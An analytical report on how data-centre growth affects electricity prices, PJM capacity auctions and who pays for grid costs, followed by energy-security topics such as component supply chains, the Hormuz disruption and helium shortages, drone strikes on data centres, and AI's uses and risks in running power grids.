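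Capacity utilisation compares average demand with the capacity an operator has contracted or installed. EPRI's averages, 75% for hyperscale sites and 57% for colocation sites, are lower than the load factors because many sites never use all the capacity they reserve. At a load factor of 80%, the two types would have the following peaks:

- hyperscale: 75% ÷ 0.8 = 94% of capacity
- colocation: 57% ÷ 0.8 = 71% of capacity.

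A colocation site with a 100 MW connection would then never use 29 MW of it, while a hyperscale site would leave only 6 MW unused. This calculation is only rough because it combines British load factors with American utilisation rates. Hyperscale sites may also have more unused capacity than this, since they run at 52% of the capacity of their installed equipment in the IEA's own model.

Operators reserve too much capacity, partly because they install servers in stages and partly because they fear they won't be able to get more later. If a utility builds lines and substations for the full 100 MW, someone has to pay for the unused part. The reserved capacity can also keep other customers from connecting.

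### Prices and demand growth from 2019 to 2024

Spencer and Singh compared changes in electricity prices with changes in demand between 2019 and 2024 in US states, European Union countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore. They combined household and industrial prices, adjusted for inflation, and found no clear relationship between the changes in price and demand. US states with faster demand growth generally did not have larger price increases, and many European countries had higher prices with flat or falling demand.

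The comparison doesn't control for fuel prices, taxes, subsidies or the energy crisis. In Europe, high prices may have caused customers to use less electricity. National and state averages can also hide price increases around a cluster of data centres. The comparison is good evidence that more demand doesn't always mean higher prices, but it can't isolate the effect of data centres.

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) estimates how demand growth and seven other factors affected prices in the 48 contiguous states. These included rooftop solar, state renewable energy requirements, exposure to gas prices and the special circumstances of California, where wildfire costs pushed prices up sharply. Between 2019 and 2024, a 10% increase in a state's electricity sales was associated with an average price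 that was 0.6 cents per kWh lower.

That is about what the spreading of fixed costs would produce on its own. With an average American price of about 13 cents per kWh, half of it fixed costs, 10% more sales would lower the price by

13 × 0.5 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1) = 0.59 cents.

The match suggests that the growth required little new investment, or that its cost had not yet reached customers' bills. Wiser and colleagues note that utilities may recover costs years after they incur them. They found that much recent grid spending went on replacing or repairing old equipment, which utilities would have had to do anyway.

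The study measures all demand growth, not just growth from data centres, and it uses only 48 observations for a model with eight factors. Customers may also use less electricity because prices have risen, which would exaggerate the link between demand growth and lower prices. Wiser and colleagues consider this effect small over five years. For households alone, the estimated price reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The paper notes that businesses led the growth in demand and that utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favour large customers. Households therefore may not have benefited from a lower average price.

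A March 2026 update, *Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), added prices for 2025. The average American price had risen by 29% since 2019, or 3% after inflation. At the end of 2024, the increase after inflation had been close to zero. The historical link between demand growth and lower prices appeared to hold in states with many data centres, but the researchers warned that the past might be a poor guide to the future and gave PJM as an example.

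### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid and wholesale markets for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area that includes Northern Virginia. Electricity suppliers there pay for the energy their customers use. They pay separately for capacity, meaning power plants that are available when demand is highest.

PJM buys most of this capacity in an auction. It forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a safety margin, which was 20% in the latest auction. Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Customers who agree to cut their demand when asked can also take part.

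PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and total costs below. The last two columns are based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Attributed to data centres | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
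| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four capacity auctions, or 46%, to data centres. It estimates the amount for 2025/26 at $9.3 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gives $6.5 billion for 2027/28 and a total of $23.1 billion for the first three auctions, which leaves $7.3 billion for 2026/27. Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) gives $6.3 billion for the latest auction.

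Monitoring Analytics makes these estimates by comparing each auction's actual cost with what it would have cost without data-centre demand. The amounts have fallen because a price cap has held down the actual cost since the 2026/27 auction, while the cost without data centres has kept rising, so the fall doesn't mean that data centres have become less important.

The last three auctions ended at the cap. The price fell slightly in July 2026 only because the cap was lower. PJM estimates that without a cap, the price would have been $555 in most of the region and $777 around Chicago, and the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more. This assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the two previous auctions.

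### Paying for data centres that don't exist yet

Most of the PJM capacity cost attributed to data centres comes from forecast demand. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the capacity cost for 2027/28. Over three auctions, forecast growth in data-centre demand added $21.3 billion, more than 90% of the $23.1 billion attributed to all data centres.

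Forecasts have such a large effect because the supply of capacity is almost fixed over a few years. According to PJM (2025), the forecast peak for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than the previous year's, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. New and upgraded power plants provided only 774 MW in the 2027/28 auction and 525 MW in the next. When supply can't keep up, a few thousand megawatts of extra expected demand can raise the price of all 138,000 MW that PJM buys.

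Power Magazine describes a PJM forecast in which peak demand grows by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 30 GW of the increase. Actual demand has grown more slowly so far. Fortune (2026) reports that PJM's demand reached a record 168.2 GW on 2 July 2026, only about 3 GW above a record set almost two decades earlier.

The forecasts may include duplicate and speculative projects, as connection queues do. Spencer and Singh note that PJM has already lowered its forecast for 2026, although its long-term forecasts keep rising. If the expected data centres don't open, customers will have paid high prices because of a predicted shortage that didn't happen.

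If they do open, PJM will actually be short of capacity. The July 2026 auction left it with 6,831 MW less capacity than its reliability standard requires, and a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it will have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk.

### From the auction to household bills

Capacity prices reach customers at different speeds. R Street's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* explains that some states pass them straight on to consumers. The jump in the 2025/26 capacity price affected bills from June 2025, after the period covered by the IEA's price comparison and the main study by Wiser and colleagues.

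FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, expected its customers' bills to rise by 11% to 20% that year, according to Utility Dive. A rough calculation that assumes a household needs 3 kW of capacity gives a similar result. The 3 kW is less than the household's peak use because homes don't all reach their peaks at the same time.

- 2024/25: 0.003 MW × $28.92 × 365 days = $32
- 2025/26: 0.003 MW × $269.92 × 365 days = $296.

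The increase of $264 would add 16% to a $1,700 annual bill. The monitor estimates that data centres account for about $190 of the $296. The next auction raised the price by much less, and PJM expected that increase to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central.

Customers don't pay the full auction total. PJM points out that some suppliers own power plants or have contracts with them, so the auction price doesn't affect what they pay for that capacity. If a supplier has to renew its contract at a higher price, this protection is only temporary.

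The total wholesale price of electricity in PJM was $116.53 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026, up 46% from $79.57 a year earlier, according to the monitor's figures (Utility Dive, 2026). Data centres accounted for $10.48 of that price, or 9%, through the capacity market. Even if they had added nothing through that market a year earlier, the $10.48 would explain only 28% of the increase. It excludes any effect of data centres on energy prices and transmission costs, so their full contribution was probably larger.

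### Flat forward prices in Texas

In Texas, another hub of data-centre growth, traders did not expect electricity prices to keep rising. On 5 March 2026, forward prices for northern Texas (prices agreed in advance for electricity delivered later) varied widely by season but stayed roughly level through 2030, according to Spencer and Singh.

Texas has no capacity market, so its power plants earn money by selling energy, at very high prices when supply is short. Traders would pay more for future electricity if they expected frequent shortages, but they evidently expected supply to keep up. Developers are adding solar, wind and batteries quickly, and many of the data centres in the connection queue may never open. State rules on large connections could also slow the growth in demand.

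Data centres could be raising electricity prices even if forward prices stay flat, because those prices might otherwise have fallen. Cheap gas can also offset the effect of rising demand. Few people trade electricity for delivery several years ahead, so forward prices for later years are less reliable than those for earlier years. Forward prices also exclude the cost of the local grid, which customers pay separately.

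The contrast with PJM still supports the idea that supply's response matters as much as demand growth. PJM attracted very little new generation even though its capacity prices rose to more than ten times their 2024/25 level.

### Who pays for the grid

Utilities recover most grid costs through charges on customers' bills, based partly on how much electricity each customer uses and partly on how much capacity each needs. A new customer usually also pays a one-time connection charge. A shallow charge covers only the direct link to the grid, while a deep charge also covers upgrades that the connection requires elsewhere on the grid.

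Suppose a data centre needs a $20 million link to the grid and $80 million of upgrades to distant lines and substations. With a shallow charge, it pays $20 million and all customers share the other $80 million. With a deep charge, it pays the full $100 million. Deep charges protect existing customers better, but they can make one developer pay for an upgrade that later customers also use.

Spencer and Singh compare the rules in several places:

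| Place | What a new data centre pays to connect |
|---|---|
| PJM | Direct connection and applicable grid upgrades |
| California | Direct connection and applicable grid upgrades |
| Germany | Direct connection and possibly a contribution based on capacity |
| Ireland | Direct connection |
| Singapore | Direct connection |

Connection charges don't fully protect other customers when a data centre uses less power than its owner promised. Suppose a utility spends $12 million a year on equipment for a 100 MW site, but the site's demand reaches only 40 MW. If the utility charges for actual demand, it recovers $4.8 million and other customers cover the remaining $7.2 million. A minimum bill based on 80 MW would recover $9.6 million and leave other customers to cover $2.4 million. An exit fee provides similar protection if the data centre closes before it has paid for the utility's equipment.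 Both measures also discourage operators from reserving capacity they don't expect to use.

Most countries still charge data centres under the same tariffs as other large customers, but some utilities have created separate rate classes, which are customer groups with their own prices and conditions. Regulators in Virginia approved one for customers above 25 MW with load factors above 75%, starting in January 2027. It includes minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. Data centres typically have load factors of 75% to 90%, so the class should cover most large ones, though a site with less steady demand could fall outside it.

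Hydro-Québec has proposed a more direct measure, charging data centres above 5 MW about twice the rate large customers pay now. This would do more than recover the cost of unused equipment and could persuade some developers to build elsewhere.

Onsite power can also shift costs to other customers. A data centre that generates its own electricity buys less from the grid, so it may pay less towards the lines it still relies on for backup. If it instead takes the output of an existing power station, as Amazon has agreed to do at Susquehanna, other customers may have to buy from more expensive plants. Federal regulators have ordered changes to PJM's rules to clarify who pays in such cases.

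### Why paying its own bill isn't enough

None of these charges prevents a data centre from raising the market price for everyone else. Suppose existing customers need 100 GW of capacity at $50 per MW per day, and data centres add 5 GW, which raises the price to $300.

- Data centres pay 5,000 MW × $300 = $1.5 million a day.
- Existing customers pay an extra 100,000 MW × $250 = $25 million a day.

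The data centres have paid the full price of their capacity, but the cost to other customers is almost 17 times that amount. Data centres could prevent this increase by adding enough new supply to meet their demand, or by using less power when supply is short.

On 4 March 2026 several large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, the companies promised to protect American consumers from price increases caused by data centres' need for energy and infrastructure. Possible measures include paying for grid upgrades and buying additional generation. The pledge is voluntary and unenforceable.

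Four months later, PJM's auction again ended at the price cap with very little new supply. This result came too soon to judge the pledge, since a power plant ordered in March 2026 could take years to open. A fair test would be whether the companies' new plants start running when their data centres do, and whether anyone would have built those plants otherwise.

### The consumer advocates' case

State consumer advocates argue that existing customers shouldn't pay for growth they didn't cause. One of them, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), also warns that heavy losses in the data-centre industry could leave ordinary customers paying for unused equipment.

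The monitor's estimates strongly support the claim that data centres have raised capacity costs in PJM, but some advocates overstate how much of the cost reaches bills. NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* says homes and businesses will pay the full $16.4 billion from the latest auction, although part of the capacity belongs to suppliers with their own plants or contracts. The monitor attributes only $6.3 billion of this to data centres. Customers could plausibly end up paying for unused equipment, particularly where utilities have no minimum bills, but that would take a downturn that hasn't happened.

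The PJM Legislators Collaborative wants PJM to leave large new loads out of the auction until they bring their own capacity, and to cut those loads' power first in a shortage. The second condition is essential. Removing data centres from a forecast would lower the price, but if they connected anyway without that condition, everyone would share the resulting risk of blackouts.

PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" auction to buy new supplies and fill the shortfall. The Joint Consumer Advocates objected that an early version would divide the cost among electricity suppliers or areas whether or not they served data centres. Howland (2026) reported in August, in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, that PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers. Federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about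 who would pay, and PJM delayed the auction in September, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

The advocates and the market monitor then asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, planned for December 2026, until PJM had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 19 November). They said that holding the auction as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability.

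Better information would be a good reason to delay the auction. PJM is introducing stricter checks on proposed data centres for its 2027 forecast, and it usually completes its forecasts in February, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). But a delay would leave less time to build power plants. PJM held its last two auctions less than two years before the delivery year, compared with more than three years normally.

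### The industry's case

Supporters of data-centre growth argue that large, steady customers make electricity cheaper by sharing the cost of the grid. Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, has said that new data centres could save its customers billions of dollars. The results for 2019 to 2024 support the argument, but they are weaker for households, so savings may go mainly to businesses. The argument also holds only where the grid has spare capacity, which PJM no longer has.

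Some analysts blame PJM's auction design instead of data centres. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and electricity markets. Only its clients can get the full rebuilt model, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

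Other evidence also suggests that PJM's problems go beyond data centres. PJM reduced the amount of capacity it credits to some gas plants, and long connection queues delayed new plants. About 15 GW of generation has retired since 2022. Monitoring Analytics, which attributes much of the cost to data centres, also criticised PJM for introducing its new market design before fully testing it. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites PJM's conclusion that the present market can't secure enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year.

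The monitor's estimates also imply that capacity would have become several times more expensive even without data centres. Dividing the cost not attributed to data centres by the capacity PJM bought gives a price of about $110 per MW per day for 2025/26 and $200 for 2028/29, compared with $29 in 2024/25.

Data centres may still be partly responsible, because a price increase can have two necessary causes. Suppose a region has 101 GW of capacity and needs 97 GW. Data centres then add 2 GW of demand, and a rule change removes 3 GW of credited capacity, leaving 98 GW to meet a need of 99 GW. Removing either the data centres or the rule change would prevent the shortage, so an analyst who tests each cause this way would attribute the whole shortage to each. The $12 billion blamed on PJM's model and the $29.4 billion attributed to data centres may therefore overlap.

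## Energy security: supply chains, conflict and AI in the power system

Events abroad can also change the cost of building and powering a data centre. In its April 2026 summary, the IEA argues that AI and energy security have become more closely linked over the past year. It cites trade restrictions affecting data-centre components, a shortage of gas turbines and attacks on data centres by combatants. It also describes AI as a tool for both protecting and attacking power systems.

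### Components made in China

China dominates the supply of several parts that the newest AI data centres need. Spencer and Singh give these shares:

| Component | Use in a data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride electronics | Lower the voltage for racks and chips, and protect computers from voltage faults | 99% of refined gallium |
| Silicon carbide electronics | Convert the grid's alternating current to 800-volt direct current, and lower the voltage at the rack | About 50% of supply |
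| Ferrite cores | Form the magnetic core of solid-state transformers | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smooth power swings and provide backup | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

The gallium figure is for refined metal, so a factory outside China that makes gallium nitride electronics may still depend on Chinese gallium. The battery figure covers factories, and sodium-ion batteries, a possible substitute, would not reduce the dependence because nearly all the factories that make them are also in China.

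Batteries are the more immediate concern because AI training sites need them now, while operators can postpone the move to 800-volt direct current and keep using conventional equipment.

China's share can also grow without an export ban. Spencer and Singh attribute the 2025 bankruptcy of the leading American silicon carbide producer, evidently Wolfspeed, to price pressure from Chinese competitors. The company kept operating and left bankruptcy within months with much less debt, so the United States did not lose its factories.

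The IEA doesn't name the trade restrictions it has in mind, but several measures fit its description:

- **Gallium:** China has required export licences since August 2023. It banned exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year, until 27 November 2026.
- **Batteries:** In October 2025 China announced licences for some lithium batteries and battery materials. It suspended the rule for a year just before it was due to take effect.
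- **Tariffs:** In January 2026 the United States raised one of its tariffs on Chinese lithium-ion batteries for uses other than vehicles from 7.5% to 25%.

The only cells covered by the Chinese battery rule were those that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, far more than lithium iron phosphate cells do. The rule also covered graphite anodes and high-grade lithium iron phosphate, which factories elsewhere would need to make lithium iron phosphate cells. It would therefore have let data centres keep buying these cells from China while making it harder for other countries to produce replacements.

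Restrictions on equipment cause disruption more slowly than a cut in fuel supplies. A gas plant stops as soon as it has no gas, but a data centre that already has its batteries can run for years after an export ban. The main risk from China's market shares is therefore that new sites open late or cost more.

### The war in the Middle East and fuel prices

The IEA published its report less than seven weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, too early to judge the war's effects. Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, carried a fifth of the world's supply of oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to MarineLink's *Oil Climbs on US-Iran Deal Uncertainty* (2026). In March, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) described oil flows through the strait as falling from about 20 million barrels a day to a trickle, and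 called this the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history.

The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026) reported that oil prices had returned to their pre-war level by 25 June as shipping approached normal, but the recovery was brief. In early July Iran fired missiles at commercial ships, and the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* still referred to the "ongoing closure" of the strait. Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, closed at $94.79 a barrel on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). That was 30% above its price on 7 July.

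Data centres use little oil directly, mostly diesel for backup generators. Gas matters more, and strikes have damaged two LNG trains (production lines that liquefy gas) in Qatar, one of the largest LNG exporters. The two trains made about 17% of Qatar's LNG. If Qatar supplied nearly all of the fifth of world LNG that passed through the strait, they made about 3% of world supply. On 5 December the energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said they would restart between the middle and end of 2029, as Varghese reports in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (2026).

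Al-Kaabi expects QatarEnergy, the state producer, to start four or five new LNG trains in 2027, including two in the United States. They could more than replace the lost output, but exports from the trains in Qatar would have to pass through the strait.

How much a rise in gas prices costs a data centre depends on where it gets its power. For a gas turbine that is 40% efficient, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas adds about $8.50 to the cost of a MWh. Importers in Europe and Asia are the most exposed, partly because many long-term Asian contracts tie LNG prices to oil prices. American data centres use domestic gas, and limited export capacity keeps its price from rising in step with prices abroad.

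Fuel prices alone are unlikely to decide where companies build AI data centres. For a 1 GW site that uses 6.1 TWh a year, a rise of $1 per MBtu in the gas price would add about $52 million a year, compared with capital costs of at least $4 billion a year. Gas prices matter much more to households and factories on the same grid, and affect whether they tolerate a large new customer.

### Helium and chip production

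Before the war, Qatar also supplied about a third of the world's helium, which companies extract when they process natural gas. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers because it conducts heat very well and, since it doesn't react with other chemicals, doesn't contaminate the wafers. Spencer and Singh write that no substitute can match these properties for making high-performance chips.

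Two figures are reported for the damage: a cut of around 14% in Qatar's annual helium exports and a temporary loss of about a third of world production. The first probably reflects damaged plants, and the second a near-total halt in production and shipping. The 14% is close to the share of LNG capacity that Qatar lost, which would be expected if helium comes from the same gas. If so, about 5% of world helium supply could be missing until 2029 even if shipping returns to normal.

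The shortage hit the places that make most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea, which makes much of the memory already in short supply for AI servers, also relied heavily on the Gulf.

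Other producers then kept more helium for themselves. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China stopped exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing didn't expect the disruption to end soon.

Chipmakers first drew on stocks and contracts with other suppliers. By July the United States was the largest supplier of noble gases, including helium, to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The United States is the world's largest helium producer. The buyers therefore replaced at least some of the lost supply, though spot prices had risen sharply.

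Qatar's exports were still severely restricted in late October, when the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the listing gives producers access to more federal financing. The United States no longer has a national helium reserve because it finished selling its federal helium system to a private company in 2024.

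A lasting shortage would reduce data centres' electricity use, because companies would have fewer servers to install. The IEA says it will monitor helium and similar inputs for this reason, but it hasn't published an estimate of the effect.

### Attacks on data centres

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company expected a prolonged recovery.

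Three weeks later, drone attacks again disrupted AWS services in Bahrain. The company didn't say whether the attacks had damaged a building, but it helped customers move their work to servers in other parts of the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

Cloud companies usually run several data centres in a region so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't stop the whole service. Attacks on several sites within days of each other defeat much of that protection. Batteries and diesel generators don't help when the building is damaged.

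Spencer and Singh expect physical security to affect where companies build data centres, particularly because some of the largest sites under construction will cost $20 billion to $50 billion. But many customers can't easily move their data to a safer country. Some governments require companies to store certain data locally, and many want more data centres of their own. About 60% of the world's people live in countries that have 9% of data-centre capacity between them.

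The effect on world electricity demand would be small. The almost 10 GW of data centres that developers have proposed in the Middle East would use about 39 TWh a year. Even if companies built all of them elsewhere, the electricity use that moved would equal 4% of the Base Case total for data centres in 2030. The loss would be much more serious for Gulf states that hoped to use cheap energy to build an AI industry.

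### AI in running the power system

AI can help a grid operator find faults before they cause outages. Sensors on a transformer record its temperature and other signs of wear, and software compares the readings with patterns that preceded earlier failures. The operator can then repair the transformer before it breaks down, which is especially useful while replacements take two to three years to arrive.

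The IEA's main example is American software that monitors more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers. Spencer and Singh write that it has significantly reduced outages, but they give no figure and cite C3.ai, which sells such software. The IEA estimated in its 2025 report that AI could shorten outages by 30% to 50% by locating faults faster.

AI can also help existing transmission lines carry more power. A line heats up and sags as its current rises, so operators often set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day, even though the line could safely carry more in cold or windy weather. Software can use sensors and weather forecasts to adjust the limit as conditions change. The 2025 report estimated that this could add up to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. That exceeds the 112 GW of data-centre capacity added by 2030 in the Base Case, but the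 extra transmission capacity may not be on lines that serve data centres, or available when they need it.

Spencer and Singh give more specific results for other uses:

- **Flexible demand:** In eight European countries, AI adjusts 1.5 million heating, ventilation and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings in response to market conditions. Together they can provide 2 GW of flexible demand.
- **Wind forecasts:** A model in Chile is up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards. Grid operators can integrate more wind power and make wind farms shut down less often.
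- **Solar forecasts:** A system in India predicts the output of individual plants, which has reduced the penalties their owners pay for inaccurate forecasts.

The European case is the most substantial. Two gigawatts is about a quarter of the average power that all of Europe's data centres used in 2025, but only 1.3 kW per device. The figure measures what the devices can do, not how much demand they actually cut in a shortage. The Chilean result is given as "up to", so the typical improvement was smaller.

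AI may eventually help with battery supply. A US laboratory used it to predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than with conventional calculations. One candidate material could cut the lithium a battery needs by about 70%. Even if that material succeeds commercially, another country would still have to build the factories.

These benefits don't depend on the giant data centres behind the growth in electricity demand. Many commercial tools for the energy sector use older forms of machine learning, and specialised models typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general-purpose ones. A country could therefore use AI to improve its grid without hosting a large AI industry.

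### Cyberattacks on the grid

Hackers could cut off electricity long before modern AI. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. They had entered the companies' office networks through deceptive emails, then spent months learning how the control systems worked.

AI could make both steps easier by writing more convincing emails, finding software flaws and analysing unfamiliar systems faster. The IEA warned in 2025 that cyberattacks on energy utilities had tripled in four years and become more sophisticated because of AI. It did not show how much of the increase was due to AI, and attempted attacks are far more common than attacks that cut power. Utilities can also use AI to detect intrusions, so the net effect on security depends partly on whether they adopt it as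 fast as attackers do.

Connecting more equipment also creates the risk that an intruder could gain control of the European platform and switch large numbers of devices on or off at once. In Northern Virginia, the accidental disconnection of 1.5 GW of data centres disturbed the grid. Continental Europe's grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW of generation, so it should withstand a 2 GW jump in demand. The danger will grow as companies connect more devices to the same platforms.

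### Barriers to wider use

Most of the successes the IEA describes are individual projects. In a 2025 IEA survey, energy companies most often named their own staff's lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to using AI. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI professionals in utilities, oil, gas and mining was on average 40% lower than in industries such as finance, technology and education. Some energy companies hire specialised AI firms instead, but those firms often know little about energy markets and regulation.

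Another problem is that records of demand, outages and equipment are scattered across old systems, often in incompatible formats. According to the IEA's summary, open data policies cover only 10% of world electricity consumption. A note in the full report defines this figure as the share of world electricity generation in countries that have such policies. It therefore doesn't measure how much data is available, which could be less if a country has a policy but publishes little.

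Some of the data don't exist yet. About 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which can record use at short intervals and send the readings automatically. For gas meters, the share is only 10% to 15%.

Security rules can also conflict with making data more open. Grid operators must by law protect their control systems, which limits the data they can share and their ability to let AI make decisions in real time. Publishing regional demand carries much less risk than publishing details of individual substations, so a data policy needs to treat them differently.

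Finally, many utilities earn more by building than by using software, because regulators often let them earn a set return on capital investment. At a 10% return, a utility that builds a $100 million line earns $10 million in the first year. If it instead pays $5 million a year for software that frees the same capacity on existing lines, it may recover the cost but earn no return. The software would save customers money, but the utility's shareholders would prefer the new line.
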